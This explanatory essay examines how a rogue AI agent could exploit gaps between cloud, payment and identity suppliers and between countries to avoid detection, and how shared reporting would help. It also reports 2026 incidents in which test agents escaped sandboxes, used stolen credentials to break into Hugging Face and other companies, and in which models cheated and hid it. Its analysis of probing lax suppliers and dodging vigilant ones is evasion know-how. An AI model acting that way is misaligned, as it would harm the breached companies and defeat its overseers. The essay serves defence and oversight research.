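# How an AI could exploit gaps between providers and jurisdictions to avoid detection, and how much shared reporting would help

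## What an AI would need to acquire, and who might notice

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running code, browsing websites, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Normally a person or company supplies the accounts and funds, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. AI safety researchers study what could happen if that arrangement broke down and an agent began to gather resources against its overseers' wishes. They class this as a form of "loss of control".

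Such an agent would still have to get computing capacity, bank accounts and company registrations from other organisations. These suppliers are spread across many countries, and they differ in how closely they check customers and in what they do when something looks wrong. An AI might therefore deal with the suppliers and countries least likely to notice it, or least likely to tell anyone else. This weakest-link argument rests on several premises, including that an AI could tell a careless supplier from a careful one.

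The AI in the argument is hypothetical. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might detect a "power-seeking agent", one that escapes its developer and accumulates computing, money, labour, energy and physical infrastructure. They wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real case, though models had managed many of the component tasks in tests. (They also talk of such an agent's "intent", and explain that this is a convenient vocabulary and no claim about what goes on inside the machine. The same goes for an AI that "chooses" a supplier.)

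The closest thing to a measurement is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the nonprofit evaluator examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether agents at work inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible and highly robust ones were out of reach, but it expected substantially more robust ones to become plausible within months. Newer models have since overtaken the ones METR examined.

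### Four resources and their suppliers

An AI would obviously need computing power. Language models run on specialised chips in data centres, and anyone who lacks the chips can rent them from a cloud provider, which knows who pays and how much capacity they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, found that providers already collect a wide range of customer information for billing and maintenance. Some also collect technical readings, such as how hard the chips are working, which help to classify the job. By design, providers typically cannot keep or inspect the customer's own data. They can therefore spot a stolen card or a sudden jump in use much more easily than they can learn what a program is for.

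An agent may not need to rent chips. With an account at an AI provider, it can send requests to a model that the provider hosts and pay by the amount of text. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate more than five million tokens (word fragments) of output a day, at a cost of around $75. That is about $27,000 a year, which would hardly stand out among business customers. But every step of the agent's reasoning then passes through the provider's systems, and only a few companies serve the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues rate this "inference chokepoint" the most reliable place to look. Their interviewees also had more confidence in it than in any other lead, though the interviews showed that the work would be harder in practice than in theory, because a rogue agent's use of computing is difficult to tell from legitimate automated traffic. In addition,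 the cloud and API companies that can see these traces are mostly not the organisations that watch for AI risk.

Then there is money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse an agent that pays its own way, and write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and C_op is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. One of their examples is an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Bollinger's very active agent would spend about $525 a week on model output alone, so the blogging would not have covered it. The example dates from 2025, though, and agents have become a good deal more capable since. The parties who could notice are banks, card companies, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, along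 with whoever pays the agent for its work. Cryptocurrency loosens this, since possession of a cryptographic key controls a wallet and no bank has to verify the holder, but the payments still leave records that analysts can study.

The last resource is a legal identity, which an agent does not have. Courts and legislatures hold a developer or operator responsible for AI software, and Qu and colleagues note that an agent without a natural person's identity has serious difficulty using ordinary banks. It would need the name of a human or a company. Company registries could notice this, as could any business that runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns and controls it. These checks began in finance to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is one of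 several proposals to extend them to large-scale cloud computing.

KYC rules fit AI agents badly because they assume a human account holder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, raises the question of who the "customer" is when an agent controls an account and transacts by itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check alongside KYC, which would establish, among other things, which legal person ultimately stands behind an agent and who can pause it or revoke its permissions. An agent acting against its overseers' wishes presumably couldn't answer those questions truthfully.

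These resources depend on one another. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money still runs on a particular host, or through an account tied to a verified identity, and that whoever shuts down that host or account can disable the agent regardless of its balance. A single supplier can therefore sometimes do a great deal to stop an agent, if it notices the problem and acts.

### From noticing to acting

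Catching a misbehaving AI takes four separate steps. Someone has to notice something odd, someone has to recognise what it is, and whoever recognises it has to tell the others who could use that knowledge. Someone then has to act, by closing an account, freezing funds or switching off a machine. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

Banks have a routine for handling suspicious activity. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a bank that spots it will typically alert an internal investigation team or ask the customer for more information. The bank may then report a confirmed case to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives such reports. Hardly any comparable routine exists for AI loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study,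 treats detection, escalation and containment as separate problems and finds gaps in all three. For example, experts do not agree on the best warning signs, and the industry has no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

A supplier can respond correctly to an AI's misconduct without recognizing that an AI is involved. Suppose a cloud company finds that a customer is paying with a stolen card. It closes the account and correctly records a case of fraud, but nothing in its job leads it to ask whether the customer was a program with no human behind it. The company can stop that account without knowing this, but it would need to know it to warn anyone else about the program.

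A correct alert at one company can do little to stop an AI agent. In a hypothetical case, an agent rents servers from a cloud company in one country. On Monday the company's fraud team notices that the payment details belong to somebody else, closes the account and logs the case in its own database. On Tuesday the agent opens an account with a second cloud company in another country, which checks the new customer against its own records and finds nothing. Meanwhile, a bank in a third country has noticed an unusual pattern of income at a young firm and has written to ask for documents. All three organisations have done their jobs, but they have delayed the agent by only a day.

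This is fragmented detection, in which each organisation sees only part of an actor's conduct and its alerts do not reach the others in time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) already included a possible requirement for compute providers to share information with one another to identify attempts at evasion.

Project Hertha measured how much fragmentation hinders the detection of money laundering. The BIS Innovation Hub, part of an international bank owned by central banks, worked with the Bank of England to build an artificial payments system modelled on Britain's, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 simulated laundering schemes. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, and each detection method could flag only 1% of accounts, so that none could score well simply by flagging more.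 Banks that looked only at their own customers found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which sees flows between all the banks but knows less about each customer, found 39%. When the banks could also use the operator's findings, they caught 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and the improvement was 26% for patterns absent from the models' training data.

The wider view helped most with unfamiliar behaviour, which is probably where an AI's conduct would fall, but it still left about half of the illicit accounts undiscovered. The experiment also leaves out much of what matters here, since it covered only one country and did not explicitly simulate business accounts. An earlier project, Aurora, also simulated collaboration across borders, and the BIS Innovation Hub reports that collaborative analysis again did better than institutions working in isolation.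 Hertha measured only detection, but its report cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns simulated accounts and the other real money, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that everything a bank detects is seized.

### Why resources gathered early might count for more

If things went badly enough, there would eventually be a general alarm, the point at which most relevant suppliers and authorities know about the AI and are trying to stop it. Early accumulation refers to the resources the AI gathers before that point, while suppliers still treat it like any other customer. After a general alarm, it has to find suppliers who have not heard about it or do not care.

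Several writers expect a capable AI to take advantage of this. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that the better a misaligned system can predict the consequences of its actions, the less often it should do things that lead humans to detect and correct it, other things equal. He adds that other things may not be equal, since human detection can also improve. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* makes the stronger claim that a superintelligent AI would avoid giving any cause for concern until it was confident of success, and would acquire hardware in the meantime. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, supposes that it might gather resources quietly for years. These arguments are based on what a very capable system would have reason to do, and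 no data support them. A weaker agent that has to pay for its servers this week cannot wait that long. Somani and colleagues make the more modest point that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Whether early resources really are worth more depends on what happens to them when the alarm comes. Suppose that a given effort yields an amount *a* before the alarm and a smaller amount *b* after it, and that a share *s* of the early holdings survives the alarm. Then the early effort leaves the agent with more only if

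s × a > b

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 100 and *b* is 10. If 30% of the early holdings survive, the agent keeps 30, so starting early helped. If defenders can freeze, trace or switch off all but 5%, it keeps only 5 and would have done better to start afterwards.

Some resources are much easier to take away from an AI agent than others. A cloud company can end a rental at once, and a bank can freeze a balance. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, as Qu and colleagues observe, but the businesses where the agent would spend the money can refuse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes escalating responses, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, denying computing infrastructure and coordinating internationally. Early purchases can also work against the agent, because each account leaves records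 that may lead an investigator to the next.

Freezing an account does not undo what the agent has already done with it, which favours the agent. The provider cannot recover computing time the agent has already used, and anything lasting the agent produced in that time, such as a piece of software or a finished job of paid work, remains after the rental ends.

Having more copies also gives an agent more time. Qu and colleagues say that a family of copies persists as long as new copies appear faster than defenders remove them. If the alarm reverses this, so that defenders remove 20 more copies a day than the agent can add, an agent with 20 copies lasts one day and one with 200 lasts ten. The larger agent still loses all its copies, but what it can do in those ten days may matter a good deal.

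### Arbitrage between providers and between countries

In finance, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. The profit is the difference between the two prices, minus transaction costs. Lawyers and economists also use the word for exploiting gaps between rules, and here it covers exploiting gaps in vigilance.

Provider arbitrage is choosing or changing suppliers because they differ in how likely they are to notice misuse or report it. Jurisdiction arbitrage is choosing where to register, rent or bank because countries differ in their checks, their reporting duties and their willingness to act. An agent could do both at once by renting from a careless company in a country that places few requirements on such companies. As in finance, the difficulty of moving matters, because a new supplier means a new application and another chance of refusal.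 Arbitrage between markets tends to close the price gap that makes it profitable, but a careless provider may not become more careful when it attracts customers who prefer carelessness.

Two other practices look much the same from outside. A firm may keep copies of its data with two cloud companies in two countries so that a fire or a bankruptcy does not ruin it. A customer may also split work or payments into small pieces to stay under a limit. The classic case is "structuring", in which someone breaks up a payment so that no single part triggers a report. US law prohibits structuring, which can happen entirely within one bank.

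If every provider and country were equally watchful, a firm would still want a backup provider and a customer would still have a reason to stay under the limit. Arbitrage would lose its purpose, because it depends on some providers or countries being less watchful than others. An agent found with accounts at four providers in three countries may be seeking out the least vigilant or guarding against an outage, and the list of accounts alone isn't enough to tell which.

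## The weakest-link argument, premise by premise

The weakest-link argument has five premises:

1. The AI wants resources and prefers to escape notice.
2. Suppliers differ in how closely they watch customers and in how much they tell one another.
3. The AI can tell which suppliers are lax.
4. The lax suppliers can provide enough for its purposes.
5. An alert at one supplier does not reach the others in time.

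If all five premises are true, an AI could gather a lot before a general alarm is raised, even though most suppliers are careful. But the premises depend on one another. For example, an AI's chances of finding a lax supplier depend a lot on what happens after it mistakenly tries a careful one.

### Whether an AI would want outside resources

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary from a careers nonprofit on METR's assessment, gives a simple reason why an AI would want computing power or money of its own. Developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems by whatever means they can find, or more precisely, about convincing the developers that they have solved them. On this account, an AI could want more computing because it helps with the current task, without having any lasting desire for power.

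In the same commentary, Wiblin reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. He adds that models often seem to know they are acting against instructions and take steps to obscure this from users. This is some evidence that an AI would hide, but hiding a shortcut from one user is very different from hiding a growing operation from several companies for a year.

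A capable AI may also not need outside suppliers. It already runs in its developer's data centres, which hold far more suitable chips than a careless hosting company is likely to have. If it could secretly run copies of itself there, reports shared between cloud companies would not help stop it.

The reply is that a company can switch off anything an AI hides inside it. As long as an AI cannot make a rogue deployment highly robust, as METR found of the agents of early 2026, it has a reason to keep something elsewhere, where its developer cannot switch it off. The weakest-link argument probably best fits an AI of middling ability, one that can run accounts and pay bills but cannot count on staying hidden inside its developer. As AIs get better at hiding there, outside suppliers may matter less to them.

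### How the least careful supplier sets the level

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everybody in a group whether or not they helped to pay. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer showed how the supply of such a good depends on the way individual efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated it with city walls. A city's defence may depend on the total work of all the builders. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall, where the enemy will climb over. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

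In Varian's model, an agent i makes an effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit and gets a value v_i if the system works. With two agents, each tries to maximise

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × v_i − c_i × x_i

where P is the probability that the system works and F combines the efforts. F is the sum of the efforts in the total-effort case, the smaller of the two in the weakest-link case and the larger in the best-shot case.

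When only the smaller effort counts, nobody gains by working harder than the least diligent agent. Everyone matches that agent, and the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the whole system is. Adding agents makes things worse if their costs differ. Suppose each agent values a working system at 1. Effort then settles where P′(x), the reliability gained from one more unit of effort, equals the highest cost in the group, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high cost. (If all the agents are identical, their number makes no difference.)

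Here the "system" is the suppliers' collective ability to catch an AI before it has gathered much, and effort is vigilance. The model assumes that each supplier gains something when the system works, which may be too optimistic. A hosting company that fails to notice an AI may suffer very little, since the harm falls mostly on other people and the AI pays its bills. The company's benefit from vigilance could be close to zero, or negative if it loses a good customer.

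A small example gives an idea of the sizes involved. Five suppliers have monthly chances of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 2% of detecting the AI if it is their customer. If *d* is the monthly chance, the chance of at least one detection in *t* months is

1 − (1 − d)^t

An AI that uses only the laxest supplier has about a 21.5% chance of being detected within a year (1 − 0.98¹²). If it uses all five, the chance that at least one detects it in the first month is about 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98).

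Improving the best supplier doesn't help detect an AI that avoids it. If the 40% supplier doubled its detection rate to 80%, an AI using the laxest supplier would still face a 21.5% chance of detection a year. If the laxest supplier raised its rate from 2% to 10%, that yearly chance would rise to 72%, and at 20% it would be 93%. For the argument to work, suppliers must differ and at least one must be very lax.

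These figures assume that the suppliers' chances of detection are independent and stay the same from month to month. Neither assumption is likely to be quite right. Suppliers that buy the same fraud-detection software will tend to miss the same customers. In the extreme case, where the 40% supplier catches everything any of the others would catch, the first-month figure for all five falls from 70% to 40%. The monthly chance might fall over time if suppliers look hardest at new customers, or rise as the AI's use grows. Detection in the example also means only that one supplier notices something wrong, which needn't lead anyone else to act.

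Defenders also fare badly in a more strategic version of the problem. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives the odds in a contest where an attacker and a defender each divide a limited budget among several points, and the attacker wins by breaking through at any one of them. With a defender's budget X, an attacker's budget Y and n points, the defender's chance of holding every point is X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. With equal budgets, the defender has a 50% chance if there is one point to guard and a 10% chance if there are five. To have a 50% chance with five points, the defender would need five times the attacker's budget. Suppliers may do worse than this because they don't have a common budget they can move to wherever it is needed. On the other hand, an AI that rents a server has to keep escaping notice every month, while the attacker in the contest has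 to break through only once.

### Why some suppliers stay careless

A supplier that sees the danger may still not improve its checks. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain why a firm can have less reason to protect itself when its neighbours don't. In their main example, an airline that screens the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to screen. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it.

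Their numerical example has two airlines, and screening costs each of them 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 because of its own bags, which is an expected loss of 200. It also faces a 10% chance of the same loss from a transferred bag if the other airline doesn't screen. A second bomb adds nothing to the damage from the first.

If the other airline screens, paying 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200 is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because in some of the cases where it would have stopped a bomb, a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. Both would prefer that they both screen, but neither can bring that about alone. Kunreuther and Heal find that the problem is worse in a computer network where one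 infected machine can infect all the rest. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one's own shrinks towards zero.

A cloud company might reason in the same way. If a suspicious customer will rent from a competitor and cause the same harm from there, turning it away improves safety less than it seems to. When screening costs differ between firms, those that screen and those that don't can coexist indefinitely. With the numbers above, an airline would never screen if screening cost it more than 200 and would always screen if it cost less than 180, whatever the other airline did.

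Unlike a bag, which doesn't choose its airline, an AI in this argument chooses its supplier. That makes it more like the burglar in another of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, who picks one of several identical houses. If one householder puts up a sign advertising an alarm, the burglar looks elsewhere and the risk to each of the other houses rises from one in n to one in n − 1, which gives the neighbours more reason to buy alarms. This result is more hopeful than the airlines' because each improvement encourages the next. But it relies on the victim being the one who failed to take precautions, whereas a hosting company with an AI for a customer mostly gets paid.

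### Telling the lax from the careful

If the AI cannot tell the 2% supplier from the 30% one, it might pick between them at random and stay for the year. Its chance of detection would then be about 60%, the average of 21.5% at the 2% supplier and 98.6% at the 30% supplier. If it picked at random among all five suppliers, the chance would be 77%. Knowing which supplier is lax would therefore greatly reduce the AI's risk of detection, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how the AI would find out.

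An AI would learn only slowly which supplier is lax by trying them out. Suppose it opens an account with one of the two, thinks it equally likely to be either, and sets off no alert for a month. The lax supplier would miss it 98% of the time, but the 30% supplier would also miss it 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it has found the lax one rise from even to 0.98/0.70, or 1.4 to 1, a probability of only 58%. The AI would need nine months without an alert to be 95% sure, and an account at the 30% supplier has only a 4% chance of going that long without one. Running more trials at once would teach the AI faster, but each would create records and add another chance of an alert. Trying all five suppliers for a month sets off at least one alert 70% of the time, as above.

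How much the alert harms the AI depends on who hears about it. If the supplier tells nobody, the AI loses one account and learns which supplier to avoid, so the failure is almost useful to it. If the news reaches all five suppliers, the AI can lose everything it holds with them after one failed probe. The objection that probing raises alerts is therefore fairly weak unless suppliers share what they know.

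Suppliers can make the AI's task harder by hiding their defences. Good evidence for this comes from car theft, because the Lojack tracking device was introduced visibly in one country and invisibly in another. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the visible case in Mexico, where Ford fitted the device to certain models in four states and its dealers publicised which ones. Thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, but 18% of the avoided thefts shifted to the same models in states without the scheme. There were about 119 fewer thefts a year among protected cars and 22 more elsewhere.

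In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had the device. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied that case in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. Gonzalez-Navarro, comparing the two countries, notes that theft risk in the covered US areas fell for all cars, with or without the device.

By analogy, a cloud company that keeps its detection methods secret protects its competitors as well as itself, because an AI can't be sure which of them to avoid. But a car thief has to get to another state, whereas an AI can apply for an account on the other side of the world with almost no effort, so visible checks could well displace more than 18% of its activity. Firms also have little commercial reason to pay for hidden detection. Kunreuther and Heal, citing Ayres and Levitt, report that American car owners who installed Lojack received less than a tenth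 of its total social benefit.

### The trouble with suppliers that advertise

Some suppliers advertise that they tolerate abuse, so customers don't need to probe them to find out. "Bulletproof" hosting companies, as Martin (2026) explains in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, rent out infrastructure on the promise that they will ignore complaints and police requests. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), one such company, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". An AI that can read the forum could learn about the company's policy without opening an account.

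Police can also read the forums. American authorities announced in October 2026 that they had seized Virtualine's website. About two weeks later, European police took down more than 100 servers belonging to StealC, a program that steals passwords. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that police had already dismantled much of StealC's network in June, and that investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine. The head of the German federal police's cybercrime department said that anyone who rebuilds after police action leaves new leads. An AI that tries to survive by moving from one lax host to another could leave leads in the same way.

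A supplier that seems lax may also be run by the police. Britain's National Crime Agency revealed in *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) that it had set up several websites that pretended to sell attacks for knocking other websites offline. Several thousand people had visited them, and those who registered got no attack tools and gave their details to investigators. The agency would not say how many such sites it ran, but it said one of its aims was to undermine trust in the criminal market. The next year it took over a real service of this kind, as described in *NCA infiltrates world’s most prolific DDoS-for-hire service* (2024).

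All this suggests that 2% a month is too low for a supplier with a criminal clientele. The company may never look at its customers, but outsiders do. If they had an independent 5% chance each month of finding the AI there, the AI's yearly risk of detection would rise from 21.5% to about 58%, close to its risk if it guessed between the 2% supplier and the 30% one. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate for an AI. A company that breaks the law for its customers may also cheat them, and an AI would have difficulty suing it.

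Lax suppliers can still operate for years, though. The Department of Justice quotes a Virtualine advertisement from September 2024, so the company had been openly seeking criminal customers for at least two years before the seizure. An AI that needed only a few months might have finished before then. The seizure also took the company's website but not necessarily its servers, and the department noted that Virtualine was still hosting an illegal site when it announced the seizure.

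An AI could instead look for an ordinary company that is just bad at detecting abuse. Unlike openly lax providers, a small provider with an overworked fraud team doesn't advertise its weakness, and criminals may not have discovered it, so the police have no special reason to watch it. But this also makes the provider hard to find, and the AI would have to search by trial and error. The AI's best option is to make its mistakes where they have few consequences, which again depends on whether alerts reach other providers.

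Either kind of supplier must also have enough of what the AI needs. Virtualine offered its servers for phishing, card fraud and spam, which don't require specialised chips.

### What changes when an alert reaches everyone

If the AI has an account with each of the five suppliers in the earlier example and they tell one another nothing, an alert closes only one account. After a month, the AI still has about four accounts on average. If every alert instead reaches all five suppliers and they all act on it at once, the AI has a 70% chance of losing all five accounts in the first month, and it has 1.5 left on average at the end of that month.

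Sharing has turned a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one. Before, the AI could rely on its account at the laxest supplier however well the others did their jobs. Now any one vigilant supplier protects all of them, including those that would never have noticed anything themselves. (The result is a little better than a pure best shot, in which only the 40% supplier would count, because each of the others adds a further chance of catching what it misses.)

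Shared reporting works only if the AI comes into contact with a vigilant supplier. If it has only ever dealt with the 2% supplier, the other four have nothing to report, and its risk of detection stays at 21.5% a year. Sharing helps when the AI tries new suppliers, moves, or needs more than the laxest one can sell it. A patient AI with modest needs could avoid all three. This is probably the most serious limit on shared reporting, although confining an AI to one poor supplier would itself be an achievement.

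The supplier that receives an alert must also be willing to act on it. According to the Department of Justice, Virtualine received notices about images of child abuse on one of its servers from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, from an American child-protection organisation and from a victim's lawyer, but went on hosting the customer. Virtualine already had the information that a reporting scheme would provide. If the laxest of the five suppliers behaved the same way, the other four would close the AI's accounts after a shared alert, but the fifth account would stay open.

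Best-shot problems have their own weakness, because people leave the work to others. In Varian's model, only the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort. The others free ride, and even that agent does too little, because it considers only its own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common in weakest-link games and most common in best-shot games, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022), a theoretical study of firms that share security costs, shows that a group including every firm can become unstable once firms can observe one another's precautions, since some do better by staying out and using the protection the others pay for.

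Free riding would reduce the gain from sharing but not eliminate it. Suppose that the 40% supplier stays vigilant and the other four let their monthly detection rates fall to 2%, trusting it to warn them. The chance that at least one supplier catches an AI with accounts at all five in the first month falls from 70% to 45%. The AI then keeps 2.8 accounts on average, still fewer than the four it would keep if nobody shared and nobody relaxed. But the arrangement is fragile, because an AI that knew which supplier was vigilant could avoid it and spread its accounts among the other four, where the chance of detection would be only 8% a month.

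So a sharing scheme also needs some way of keeping its members vigilant. Varian shows that the right legal rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. If one party's effort can protect everyone, a court or regulator can make whoever could have prevented a failure most cheaply pay for it. That isn't enough in general when the outcome depends on whoever makes the least effort, so the law has to set a standard of care and make those who fall below it pay for the damage.

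Kunreuther and Heal suggest an industry can do some of this itself. The airlines' association, IATA, could require its members to screen all their bags, and members could refuse transferred bags from any airline that didn't. That would give a careless airline a reason to improve, because it needs other airlines to carry its connecting passengers. A careless hosting company also needs other firms, to connect it to the internet and process its payments. Those firms could cut it off for ignoring alerts, if they were willing to lose its business.

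## What AI agents did in 2026, and who noticed

Between January and July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability acted against real companies and people without authorisation. In most cases, the testers found out weeks or months later. The incidents are the best evidence so far of how an AI behaves when it needs something from outside, and of how well outsiders notice. They are weaker evidence of whether an AI would gather resources for itself, because every agent was working on a task that a developer or tester had set, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

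### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI were attempting a very hard set of hacking exercises. Some escaped their closed test environment and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. According to the dates in OpenAI's technical report, they were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.

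Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, so it probably detected the agents within about a day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

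OpenAI worked that out on 20 July. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July its security monitoring flagged odd activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into the production systems.

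Detection was fragmented in this case. Hugging Face had a record of the attack that included the name of an OpenAI server, while the attackers were on OpenAI's own computers. Linkability, the chance that defenders can recognise that one actor runs two accounts, was high only after the two companies compared what they had. The comparison took less than a day.

Other companies also had some of the evidence. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts at four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners, so presumably at least some of them had not known.

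### Warnings that stayed inside one company

OpenAI could have caught the agents much earlier. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test in which agents were again using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared system. The responders took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

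Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board, so the clean-up had delayed them by about three days. The leaders of the response had not known about the old board or understood why it mattered.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July, and all the relevant knowledge was inside one company. Sharing reports between companies would not have shortened that delay, because the people who would have written the report did not have the facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also describes a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

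Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

### What one public report set off

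OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began checking on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By 24 July they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April.

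On 27 July Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found incidents that it had overlooked for up to sixteen weeks. The evidence was in its own logs, but it had lacked a reason to look. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that the July search had skipped a set of transcripts, and that in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

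Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models in previously reported cases.

Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but thought it did not need to tell the public. By September it was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

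The delays in the cases with known dates vary a great deal:

| Whose agents | When they acted | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Google | May | End of July | 2 to 3 months |

The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim noticed the attack and said so publicly. One case can't prove much, and this attack, on Hugging Face, was also the largest and noisiest. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, so OpenAI would probably have found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had published nothing. But Hugging Face's investigation made the match immediate.

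The effect on Anthropic is much clearer, because the company says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. The disclosure may also have led indirectly to Google learning of the break-ins in its own case. Irregular had run those tests too, and Google learned of the break-ins within days of Anthropic notifying Irregular, but this link is only an inference from the dates.

In its announcement, OpenAI told other developers what kind of failure to look for, but did not give Anthropic a list of accounts to block. This kind of help is much looser than the formal sharing schemes that banks and technology companies run. It worked because the other developers had nearly the same problem and had kept their records. Anthropic could search complete transcripts, including the reasoning its models wrote down as they worked. If an AI ran a copy of itself on rented servers, neither its developer nor the cloud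 company would have such transcripts, so three days is close to a best case.

There is also reason to think these delays are too long, because the developers had tools that would have caught much of this but had not applied them to the tests. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July.

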